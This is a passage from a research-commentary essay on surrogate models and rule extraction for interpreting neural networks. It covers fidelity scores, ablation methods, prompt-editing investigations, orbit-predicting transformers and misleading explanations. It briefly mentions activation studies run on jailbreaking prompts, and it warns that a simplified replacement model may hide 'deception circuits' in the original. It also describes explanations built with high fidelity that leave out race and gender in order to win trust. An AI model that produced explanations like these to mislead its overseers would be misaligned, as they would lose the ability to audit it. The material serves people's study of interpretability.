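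It is easier to check whether the rules describe the classifiers. On the 281 test inputs where the classifier disagreed with the label, the rules matched the classifier only 66.2% of the time. When Gao and colleagues kept the same variables but refitted the weights to the labels instead of the classifier's predictions, fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the rules still matched the classifier on 63.7% of its errors. The refitted rules were not wholly independent of the classifier, however, because its predictions had already been used to choose the variables.

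In another of their experiments, fidelity rose while the description got worse (in Bonasera and Carrizosa's terms, external fidelity rose and internal fidelity fell). They trained a small separate network to predict the 16 variables from the text, so that the frozen rule could run without the classifier. When the network was trained only to reproduce the variables, it got all 16 right for 18.4% of texts, yet the rule's fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%. When it was also trained to match the classifier's decisions, it reproduced the variables less accurately overall, but fidelity reached 93.3%. Its mistakes tended to push the rule towards the classifier's decision.

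The best evidence that the variables matter to the classifier comes from deleting words. For each text, Gao and colleagues took the variable that contributed most to the rule's verdict, deleted the words where it was on, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. On all six tasks, it did so more often than after random deletions, by an average of 12.45 percentage points. Deleting "dark" and "shameless" from the toxic message reversed the verdict, whereas deleting "won" and "best" did not. These results are evidence that the classifier uses the rule's variables, but variables that capture a shortcut would pass the same test.

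### Disabling activations

Deleting words from the input may change several variables at once. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) intervenes inside the model instead. The paper's method, MechaRule, starts with an extracted rule that predicts when the model succeeds at a task, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" for arithmetic. It then disables an activation by setting it to its average value, and records the share of outcomes that change among inputs that match the rule (δ₊) and among those that don't (δ₋).

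Suppose that disabling one activation spoils 60% of the correct answers to sums that match the rule and 5% of the correct answers to other sums. The activation's strength is the larger share, 0.6, and its selectivity is the difference, 0.55. MechaRule keeps activations with a strength of about 0.2 or more. For each one, it fits a new rule that predicts which inputs will get a different answer when that activation is disabled.

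Testing tens of thousands of activations one at a time would take too long, so the method disables them in groups, discards groups whose effect is too small, and splits the rest in half. Where Sovrano and colleagues could also test every candidate, this search found 129 of the 133 strongest activations with about 2% of the work. It found only 66% of all activations above the threshold, because a weak effect can go undetected in a large group.

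The researchers tested the method on arithmetic and on jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets a model to give a harmful answer. Across three models with up to 7 billion parameters, they found 1,749 influential activations. For 399 of them, the fitted rule predicted the changes well on held-out inputs, with a Matthews correlation of at least 0.70. The rest, more than three quarters, affected the outcome but had no readable rule that met this standard.

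As a control, the researchers shuffled the success labels before extracting the starting rules, and the number of good final rules fell from 399 to 124. This is evidence that a starting rule is useful only if it corresponds to something in the model. The last step still fits real changes in behaviour, so the 124 are not simply false alarms. Dividing the inputs by similarity of activations, with no starting rule, produced 342 good rules, so the extracted rules contributed less than the comparison with shuffled labels suggests.

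The intended rule for arithmetic is known. Qwen2-7B, the best of the three models, answered 71.8% of the problems correctly. For 72.8% of the problems it got wrong, disabling at least one of 135 activations produced the right answer. One would expect this if the activation carried a misleading shortcut, but with 135 attempts per problem, some corrections may be accidental. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that many of the errors were near misses.

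MechaRule was also run on HANS, a test set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built in 2019 to detect known shortcuts in judging whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. It fails on "The judge thanked the clerk" and "The clerk thanked the judge", which use the same words but describe different events. Qwen2-7B was right on 61.5% of 1,024 examples, and the method found 23 rules that also held on new inputs. The count doesn't show whether any of these rules concerns the reuse of words, which a ground-truth check would have to establish.

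Disabling an activation shows at most that the model depends on it. The model may depend on other activations too, and a different rule might predict the same changes. The average value is also artificial, so the model may fail because its internal state is abnormal, much as the Pong networks may have failed because a paddle was missing from the screen.

### Editing the prompt and asking again

Karvonen and colleagues test explanations without opening the model at all. Their pipeline, CHIVE, uses one language model to investigate another:

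1. Sample 30 responses from the target model for each of many real user prompts.
2. Have the investigator read them and flag an unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator propose causes and test them in 5 to 15 experiments, each of which edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge rate how well the experiments support the explanation.

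One investigation tested Google's model Gemma-3-27B on a JavaScript function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With 10 and 2 as inputs, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b` without changing the arithmetic, the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as `upper` and `lower`, also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset` did not.

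This is a complete case of a correct explanation of a wrong rule. The edits show that Gemma relies on the names, although the code itself determines the right answer. The original function is a conflict input because its names imply one range and its arithmetic another. No experimenter planted the shortcut, and the investigator didn't have to suspect it beforehand, having formed the hypothesis after noticing the error.

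Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They count the claim that an edit changes a behaviour as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15, and they leave out cases in between. The gap is sensible, because with 30 responses on each side, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of up to 13 points. According to its account of the data (2026), *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reused the pipeline to make training data with only 10 responses per prompt, which raises the maximum standard error to 22 points.

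The tools that read activations failed on this kind of claim. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour, and none of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but one tool explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims about effective edits. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post on the same work, cautions that most of these behaviours were simple, and that the tools may be more useful where nobody can construct a realistic edited prompt.

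Prompt editing can also mislead, because an edit can change several things at once and some behaviours, such as the name a model gives a character in a story, shift with any rewording. A few edits to one prompt also cover far fewer inputs than a surrogate is meant to describe, so we can't tell from the finding about `randomNum` how often Gemma relies on names over arithmetic in other code.

The edits also cannot show whether a model's reading is correct when the task has no standard of correctness. In another investigation, the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted" led a model to turn a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. When the investigator changed "hooked on" to "love", the story remained a comedy. This edit showed what the model responded to, but no experiment on the model can settle whether a writer should have read the phrase as a hint of addiction, because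 that is a matter of taste.

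## Surrogates compared with the law that generated the data

The gravitational force between a star and a planet follows a known law, so researchers who simulate orbits can compare a network, and any equation extracted from it, with the law that generated the data.

Kepler's 17th-century description of planetary motion is geometric: each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton explained the ellipse by a force,

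F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's description predicts where a planet will be, while Newton's also applies to problems other than predicting orbits.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits had learned anything like Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded every body's position at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that a transformer with 109 million parameters could treat positions like words and predict the next one. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet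 had not moved since the previous step.

These scores cannot distinguish Kepler's description from Newton's. The simulation leaves out the attraction between planets, so every orbit is an ellipse, both descriptions give the same positions, and there are no conflict inputs. Vafa and colleagues therefore had the network predict the force, which only Newton's law provides.

They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true force vectors for the orbits of the solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the rest poorly. In a broader test, they fine-tuned 100 copies of the network, each on 100 examples labelled with a different simple function of the true state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). If the network had organised its knowledge around this state, the copies should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. They often didn't, and they often made similar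 predictions for orbits in different states.

### Five equations from one network

Symbolic regression searches for the form of an equation as well as its coefficients, whereas ordinary regression only estimates the coefficients of a form chosen in advance. A typical program starts with random formulas, keeps those that fit the data best for their length, and makes new ones by changing a symbol or combining parts of two formulas. After many rounds, it returns a short formula that a person can read. When the data are a network's predictions, the formula is a surrogate of the network.

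Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the magnitude of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems of one star and one planet. They added two labelled points from each of 1,000 test systems. They then drew 1,000 points from the test set and had a program called PySR look for a formula that gives the network's prediction in terms of m₁, m₂ and r. The formula could use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, exponentials and inverses, up to a size of 20. Newton's law needs only about ten symbols. Five such draws, which the paper calls galaxies, gave five equations:

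| Sample | Force proportional to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) | Ignores one mass |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | Same force everywhere on an orbit |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | Same force everywhere on an orbit |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Force changes sign as r grows |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) | Same force everywhere on an orbit |

As a control, the researchers replaced the transformer with a nearest-neighbour model that receives the true state. For each new state, it finds the two most similar labelled states and predicts from their forces. The same symbolic regression, applied to its predictions, returned Newton's law for all five samples.

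### What the control proves

The control shows that the search can recover the law's formula from a thousand points, despite the small errors of a nearest-neighbour model.

The fidelity of the five equations to the transformer is unknown. The paper's appendix gives the search settings in detail but no R² or other measure of agreement between the equations and the transformer's predictions. Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well, so obtaining five equations does not show that each one fits.

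The equations give some reason to doubt it. The second, third and fifth give values that differ by less than a factor of two between any two systems, whereas the true forces in systems simulated this way can differ by a factor of more than a billion. The fourth changes sign whenever the distance grows by about three times the distance from the earth to the sun, although the magnitude of a force cannot be negative. The fine-tuned network may have predicted nearly the same force for everything, in which case several near-constant formulas would describe it about equally well and the differences between them would mean little. Otherwise, the equations miss most of what the network did.

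Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But according to the appendix, the five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. A fixed network computes a single function, and random samples from one population differ only by chance. An equation that describes the function well on one sample should therefore do about as well on the other four. Scoring each equation on the other four samples, and Newton's law on all five, would show whether any of the equations describes the network better than Newton's law does.

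The nearest-neighbour control also had more information than the transformer, because it received the masses directly while the transformer received only positions. In these simulations, a planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass has almost no effect on its orbit, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The transformer could therefore learn the scale of the force in a test system only from the two labelled points.

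But missing masses cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers rescaled the forces on the eight planets of our solar system so that the largest force on each orbit had length 1. This removes the masses, but the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their motion contains information about both masses. The extracted equation, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was also wrong, although it does decrease with distance.

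A more informative control would be a transformer fine-tuned on enough true forces to predict them well, or on forces from an invented law such as F ∝ m₁m₂/r. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who used symbolic regression to recover Newton's law of gravitation from a neural network trained on orbits, but that network had Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture.

### A wrong network, a bad extraction or an effect of fine-tuning?

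The comparison with true forces is good evidence that the fine-tuned network predicts forces badly, and it doesn't require a surrogate. Without a fidelity score, we can't conclude that the five equations faithfully describe a wrong rule. Given how they change between random draws, it is more likely that the extraction failed.

Fine-tuning limits what either result shows about the original network, which never predicted a force. Fine-tuning gave the network that new task and changed its weights, so even a perfect equation for the new outputs would not describe how the network had predicted orbits. Vafa and colleagues chose this test because they hold that a network has learned Newtonian mechanics only if it readily generalizes from a few examples in a Newtonian way. That standard is reasonable for a network that people want to reuse on new problems, but a network could fail the test and still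 contain accurate information about forces in a form that this fine-tuning did not use.

### Do other training choices lead to Kepler or Newton?

The most detailed reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), attributes part of the failure to the 7,000 bins. Each bin's embedding starts as a random list of numbers, so the network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours in space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear fit from the embeddings to the true coordinates had an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a deal-breaker for learning a law that depends on distance. That may be too strong, because the network predicts positions almost perfectly and could store them in a form that a linear fit misses.

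They then trained new transformers that receive coordinates as plain numbers, on orbits around a fixed star of constant mass. To keep small errors from accumulating, they added noise to the past positions during training. They also varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use, and fitted linear probes to its internal activations. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes:

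| Context length | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The result for two positions follows naturally from the mechanics. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only the last two positions can continue the motion in a straight line, but it needs the acceleration to bend the path correctly. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The longer contexts also gave more accurate predictions, so someone choosing a network by its accuracy would pick the Keplerian one.

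In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu (2026) answers the title question with "They learn Kepler's laws!" The evidence comes from the new transformers with long contexts, not from the network that Vafa and colleagues trained. *Drawing Auxiliary Lines*, a small personal project, reused the probes and also found that a model with a context of 100 was closer to Kepler's laws than to Newton's.

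A probe shows that a quantity can be read from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it, an objection Vafa and colleagues raise to probes in general. The probes also do not produce an equation, and, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the researcher must know which quantities to look for. The reply shows that training choices affect which description is easier to read from a network, but it cannot establish whether the five equations described the original network.

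*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original design. Its transformers are about the same size and also use bins, but were trained on 100,000 orbits instead of 10 million. The researchers fine-tuned each network on 25 true forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. Ordinary training gave an average of 0.337. The average rose to 0.544 when the network predicted changes in position relative to the star and an extra training term linked its internal states from one time step to the next. Since the direction of the force does not depend on the masses, the low value for ordinary training is further evidence that missing masses are not the main problem. The improvement comes from a single pretraining run, and 0.544 is still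 far below the value of 1 that Newton's law would give.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports how closely an extracted law fits a different kind of predictive model, one trained on simulated positions and velocities. It compares the frequencies of the model's internal components with the sizes of the orbits. Under Kepler's third law, frequency is proportional to size to the power −1.5. The fitted power was −1.4991, with an R² of 0.99999999, so the relation describes those components very well. But any model that predicts orbits accurately has to get their periods right, so the fit is little evidence that the model represents forces.

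### Eshbaugh's linearity score

Most tasks have no known law, so researchers can compare a surrogate only with measured outcomes. Eshbaugh does this and calls the fidelity of a linear surrogate the "linearity score". On an artificial task, y = x sin(x) plus noise, the network had an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was about zero, correctly indicating that no straight line describes the network.

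The insurance figures are harder to interpret. On the true costs, the network has an R² of 0.87, the regression fitted directly to the costs has 0.78, and the surrogate has 0.67. Losing the network's non-linear part explains the fall from 0.87 to 0.78, because the regression has no non-linear part either, but it does not explain the further fall to 0.67.

A little algebra shows where that fall must come from. Let y be the true cost, f the network's prediction, x the inputs and C their covariance matrix. The slopes of the regression are

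C⁻¹Cov(x, y) = C⁻¹Cov(x, f) + C⁻¹Cov(x, y − f)

The first term on the right gives the slopes of the surrogate, and the second gives the slopes of a linear fit to the network's errors. If the errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, the second term is zero. If the errors also average zero, the regression and the surrogate are the same line, so they must have the same R².

If both lines were fitted and scored on the same sample, the gap between their R² values, 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11, is the part of the network's error that follows a linear trend in the inputs, as a share of the variance in costs. The network's whole error is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so about 85% of it would be a linear trend, and adding a linear correction would raise the network's R² to 0.98. It would be odd for training to leave so much error that a linear correction could remove. More likely, the lines were fitted and scored on different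 samples, in which case some of the gap is due to chance or to differences between the samples. Either way, the 0.11 does not measure the accuracy lost by replacing a network with a straight line.

The housing experiment also tested the surrogate on the bottom 10% of incomes. Fidelity was 0.29 there and about 0.65 in the middle group, but the surrogate's error exceeded the network's by less, 0.128 compared with 0.199. So the surrogate came closer to the network's accuracy in the group where it imitated the network worst. One possible reason is that R² divides the disagreement by the variance of the network's outputs. If the predicted prices of homes in the poorest areas vary little, even a modest disagreement gives a low score.

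Neither dataset demonstrates a shortcut. Eshbaugh identifies no misleading cue that the network used in place of a better one, and a network can be inaccurate on high incomes because its training data contained none.

### True to the model or true to the world?

Whether the insurance surrogate is a good explanation depends on what an explanation should give its reader. In *SIDEs*, a philosophical paper on explainable AI, Sullivan (2024) separates how an explanation represents a model from how the model represents the world.

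The choice can affect even a single importance score. Suppose the apple network uses only the lane, and soft apples are usually on lane 2. To calculate a SHAP score for firmness, the analyst must estimate the network's output when the lane is unknown. If the analyst fills in the lane of a randomly chosen apple, firmness gets no credit, because the network ignores it. If the analyst instead uses a lane typical of apples with the same firmness, firmness gets some credit, because it helps to predict the lane. The second score therefore reflects how the features occur together in the data, as well as how the network uses them.

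People who have to approve, repair or retire a network have good reason to insist on explanations that are faithful to it, as Zhou advised for anyone trying to understand a network. An explanation adjusted to sound more like the inspector would hide from them that the network relies on the lane.

Cynthia Rudin, whose objection Sullivan discusses, argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so a simpler one must be wrong in some cases. Rudin concludes that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions.

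Sullivan replies that science is full of successful distortions. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that particles do not interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. Leaving them out shows which factors matter. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. This simplified the calculation but put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. On one influential account of idealisation, therefore, a model may distort only things that make no difference to the result.

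This is a stricter test than a fidelity score. A lane tree that disagrees with the network on ten unusual apples in a thousand still includes the feature that makes the difference to the network's answers, whereas a firmness tree with the same score replaces it with one the network ignores, much as the nitrogen model attributed to farms what was due to roads. Sullivan finds that leading methods for explaining individual predictions often fail as idealisations, so the argument for simplification does not justify every simple explanation.

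Many readers use surrogates to learn about the world, which is an argument for judging surrogates by whether they are true of it. A physicist who extracts an equation from a network hopes to learn about planets, and a doctor who reads a rule about a disease will probably take it as a statement about patients. Vafa and colleagues describe a similar hope for large predictive models, that learning to predict sequences can uncover deeper truths. A faithful account of a wrong rule misleads these readers, and a high fidelity score misleads them further by making the account seem more authoritative. Sullivan notes that some philosophers require a further link between the model and the world before they count something as an explanation.

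That link cannot replace agreement with the model. The exact automata for Parity matched the language, but they came from transformers that failed on long strings, and anyone who trusted the automata would have trusted the transformers too. It is also easy, in writing, to confuse what is true of the model with what is true of the world. The analyst at the apple plant can truthfully write "the network calls apples on lane 2 bruised" but not "apples on lane 2 are bruised", and a tree with "lane 2: bruised" on one branch can be read either way.

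## Extractions that fail and still score highly, and the checks that tell them apart

An extracted rule that tests the lane at least gives the analyst something to investigate, but if the network relies on the lane and the extracted tree tests firmness and colour, nobody at the plant has a reason to look further.

### Explanations that left out race and gender

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied how people react to explanations of this kind. They first proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong input. Suppose a model's two numerical inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every case it receives. The model answers "yes" when x₂ is zero or more and ignores x₁. An explanation that tests x₁ instead agrees with the model every time.

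The two inputs don't have to match perfectly. Suppose a model uses features that it should ignore, such as race. A second theorem shows that some explanation without those features disagrees with the model on at most

u + 2r + a

of cases. Here u is the disagreement of the best unrestricted explanation, r is the disagreement between the model and the best model that lacks the features, and a is the extra disagreement from keeping the features out of an explanation of that second model. With u = 1%, r = 1.5% and a = 0, an explanation that never mentions race can have a fidelity of at least 96%. The value of r is small when the remaining features reveal the missing ones, as a postcode may reveal race.

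The experiment used records of about 32,000 defendants whom US state courts had released on bail. The model predicted whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime, and it was right on 83.3% of test cases. It was a short list of if-then rules that used race and gender. Because the model was readable, the researchers knew which features it used and could show it to people for comparison.

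In a survey, 47 law students named race and gender as the features such a model should most clearly ignore, and earlier jail terms and missed court dates as those it should use. Lakkaraju and Bastani then adapted an existing extraction method to control which of these features an explanation contained. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

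| What the student saw | Includes race and gender | Includes jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The explanations differ by only 1.6 points in fidelity, but trust ranges from 10% to 88%. Explanation 2 led students to the same verdict as the model did, although it was also partly inaccurate, because the model did not use jail terms or missed court dates. Each group had only about ten people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between one in ten and seven or more in ten is hard to attribute to chance. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

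The fidelity scores came from other defendants in the same records. Changing only a defendant's recorded race could have revealed the omission, because the model's answer would sometimes have changed while the answers of explanations 1 and 3 never would. In a related test, the researchers let six more students ask how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) also found in user studies that the better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it.

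Lakkaraju and Bastani left the features out on purpose, but an ordinary extraction can omit features by accident, as happened with the maize schedule. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes experiments in which Guidotti compared explanations with rules known in advance. As the number of features grew, rule-based methods failed to recover all the features in the rules, and high fidelity did not reliably indicate a correct explanation.

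### Simplified networks that behave differently on new data

Researchers sometimes simplify a network by compressing some of its internal numbers, then study the compressed copy. Because this surrogate is made from the network's own parts, it might seem more trustworthy than a separate decision tree. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) compared such copies with their originals on familiar and unfamiliar data.

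They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The network had to predict closing brackets, which requires finding the last opening bracket that is still unmatched. The first layer appears to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second appears to look back for the most recent bracket at the same depth. The second layer selects positions by comparing lists of 32 numbers that represent them.

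The researchers simplified this comparison in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most across 1,000 training strings.
- They replaced each list with the nearest of a small set of typical ones.
- They made the layer look only at its highest-scoring position, instead of spreading its attention over several.

With only four directions, the copy matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the copy differed from it considerably. The compressed copies kept track of whether the depth was odd or even but lost some of the exact depth. They therefore tended to look back too far, missing the correct bracket by an even number of places. An analyst who relied on such a copy would have predicted errors that the original network does not make.

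The copy that looked at a single position had the opposite fault. It matched the original on both familiar and new patterns. But the original was about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than in training, and the copy was slightly more accurate, so it would have overstated the network's reliability. A simplification can evidently match the original on one kind of unfamiliar data but not on another.

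Friedman and colleagues found a similar effect in larger networks that complete computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The copy consistently agreed with the original less often in the new languages. In the most extreme case, simplifying one component that helps to repeat earlier words reduced agreement on those words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages, though 75% is already low enough to suggest that the copy is unreliable. The researchers found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java, or for one of two tests on a language of simple commands. All the networks were small. The researchers also simplified only one component at a time, and simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps.

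Compression can also make a good network look as if it had learned a shortcut. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) examined a network that identifies both an easy feature of its input and a hard one. When they kept only the two directions in which its internal activations varied most, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly. It did no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four directions. Someone who studied only the two-direction copy would conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

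Some newer tools replace parts of a language model with a more readable network that reproduces the original's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, warns that the replacement may contain features the original lacks. The replacement may also lack features the original has, so finding no "deception circuits" in it does not show that the original model has none.

A test can expose errors like these without consisting entirely of unfamiliar data. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) considers an explanation whose average loss is within ε₀ of the model's on ordinary data but exceeds it by δ in some rare region. If inputs from that region replace a share

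λ = (Δ + ε₀) / δ

of the test data, the explanation's loss will exceed the model's by at least Δ. Suppose the firmness tree disagrees with the network on 2% of ordinary apples and on every conflict apple. Counting disagreement as loss, ε₀ is 0.02 and δ is 1, so replacing 32% of the sample with conflict apples is enough to raise disagreement to at least 30%. To use this result, the analyst still has to find the region.

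### Agreement on answers, causes and internals

Fidelity measures only how well a surrogate predicts a model's output for a given input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines an interpretability task by the distribution of questions the explanation must answer, the permitted class of explanations, and the measure of error. A surrogate can do well on "what is the output for this apple?" and badly on "what would the output be if the apple had come down the other lane?"

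*Surrogate Fidelity* measures agreement on both kinds of question for language models. Its open models stand in for closed ones but were not built to imitate them. The same measurements would work for an extracted surrogate. Eleven models from four families, all from 2025 or earlier, answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds of the answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much the log-odds changed.

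The table gives the median r² over pairs of models, where 1 means a straight line predicts one model's values exactly from the other's. The structural rows cover only open models because the internals of closed models are not accessible.

| Level | What the researchers compared | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Log-odds of the answers | 0.718 |
| Causal | Change in log-odds after removing a sentence | 0.451 |
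| Structural | Size of the change in internal activations | 0.843 |
| Structural | How far that change points towards "yes" or "no" | 0.201 |
| Structural | Average attention to each part of the text | 0.904 |

Two models can agree fairly well on the answers but much less on which sentences matter. Agreement on the effects of removing sentences was 0.451, and random variation doesn't explain the gap from perfect agreement, because repeated sampling put the highest attainable value at 0.913 or more. When the researchers removed single words instead, agreement on the effects fell to 0.168, while agreement on the answers was 0.719.

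Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 comes from mixing questions whose correct answer is "yes" with those whose correct answer is "no". Models that usually answer correctly will have high log-odds on the "yes" questions and low log-odds on the "no" questions, which raises the r² for answers but not for effects. The medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for effects on the "yes" questions, and 0.407 and 0.429 on the "no" questions. When the researchers counted only questions that both models got right, agreement on effects was clearly higher than agreement on answers.

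This qualifies the claim that models agree more on answers than on reasons, but it strengthens the case against relying on agreement in answers. Much of that agreement comes from both models usually being right. A firmness tree and a network that follows the lane agree on ordinary apples for the same reason.

Similarity between the models' internals is also an unsafe substitute. Average attention has the highest agreement in the table, but one model's attention typically predicted only about 0.2% of the variation in another's response to missing sentences. For models without attention, such as tree ensembles, Bonasera and Carrizosa describe a common measure of internal fidelity, which is the correlation between the two models' rankings of features by importance. This measure has the same faults as the importance scores it uses, some of which assign importance to features that the model ignores.

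Researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to guess which sentence had most influenced GPT-4o, a closed one. On the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, Qwen named the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple method based on shared words. On the other two thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time, a difference that an average fidelity score does not show.

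Removing a sentence can also produce a passage unlike those the models normally receive, so the odd text itself may cause some of the measured changes.

### A rule that has to survive an intervention

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, set out four criteria for a faithful surrogate, one of which requires an intervention inside the model. Their subjects are networks that receive a table of labelled rows and predict the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers proposed a simple rule for the final step of each network:

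- In TabPFNv2, each new row attends to the labelled rows at a late layer. Those rows vote on the label, with weights equal to the attention they receive.
- In TabICLv2, the activations of the labelled rows are averaged for each class, and the new row gets the label of the nearest average.

A rule counts as faithful if it meets all four criteria:

1. Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
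2. Its accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
3. Its answers agree with the model's at a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8.
4. It still matches the model after an intervention that preserves only the parts the rule names.

Cohen's κ is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If a network labels 2% of apples as bruised, a tree that labels every apple as unbruised has a fidelity of 98% but a κ of 0.

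The fourth criterion is the most useful addition to an ordinary fidelity test. Suppose the apple network classifies an apple as bruised only if it is both on lane 2 and soft. In the old season, nearly all apples on lane 2 were soft, so a tree that tests only the lane almost always agrees with the network. An analyst might check the tree by giving every apple the same lane number. The network's answers change, which shows it depends on the lane, so the tree appears to pass.

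For the fourth criterion, the analyst does the reverse, keeping each apple's lane and shuffling the firmness readings between apples. If half the apples are soft and half are on lane 2, half of those on lane 2 now have a firm reading. The network classifies these as sound, while the tree still classifies them as bruised. Agreement falls to about 75%, so the tree fails. Together, the two tests show that the lane is necessary to the network's answers but not sufficient.

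Biloš and colleagues report that the voting rule met the joint standard on 40 of 49 datasets and the nearest-average rule on 43. This evidence is weaker than the criteria because, according to the appendix, the researchers applied only the first two thresholds and assumed that the intervention always succeeds. The voting rule averaged 80.4% accuracy and TabPFNv2 85.4%, a gap of 5 points when the limit is 3. On a third network, Mitra, the voting rule fell 4.5 points short, and there they say that it does not fully meet the standard.

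The main intervention on TabPFNv2 also removed the named part instead of preserving it. When the researchers made the network attend equally to all labelled rows at that layer, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%. They acknowledge that this shows only that the attention pattern is necessary, and that later parts of the network may still contribute when there are many classes. For TabICLv2, the evidence listed under the fourth criterion is that the voting rule fails, which does not test whether the nearest-average rule includes everything that matters.

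Swapping the rules gives better evidence that the two networks work differently. TabPFNv2's voting rule, applied to TabICLv2's activations, scored 39.5 points below TabICLv2's own accuracy. TabICLv2's nearest-average rule, applied to TabPFNv2's activations, scored 33.1 points below TabPFNv2's. Comparing only the outputs could miss this difference, because the two networks give the same label 93.4% of the time.

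The researchers also used the rules to predict what would damage each network. Flipping the labels of the most central rows should corrupt a vote, and replacing values with their ranks should disrupt a rule that depends on distances. Both predictions held, but each attack hurt both networks. TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points from flipped labels and 8.0 from ranks, while TabICLv2 lost 3.3 and 10.1. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of which rule belongs to which network.

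### Six checks

The plant needs to distinguish three cases: a faithful report of the lane rule, a failed extraction that raises a false alarm about a good network, and a failed extraction that falsely reassures it about a network that follows the lane. Most of the checks for this have already appeared, but two need some care.

Testing a method on a control model that follows the intended rule can show whether the method falsely reports a shortcut. But a method that always returns firmness and colour would pass this test, because that is the right answer for this control. Catching this false reassurance requires another control model, with a planted lane rule.

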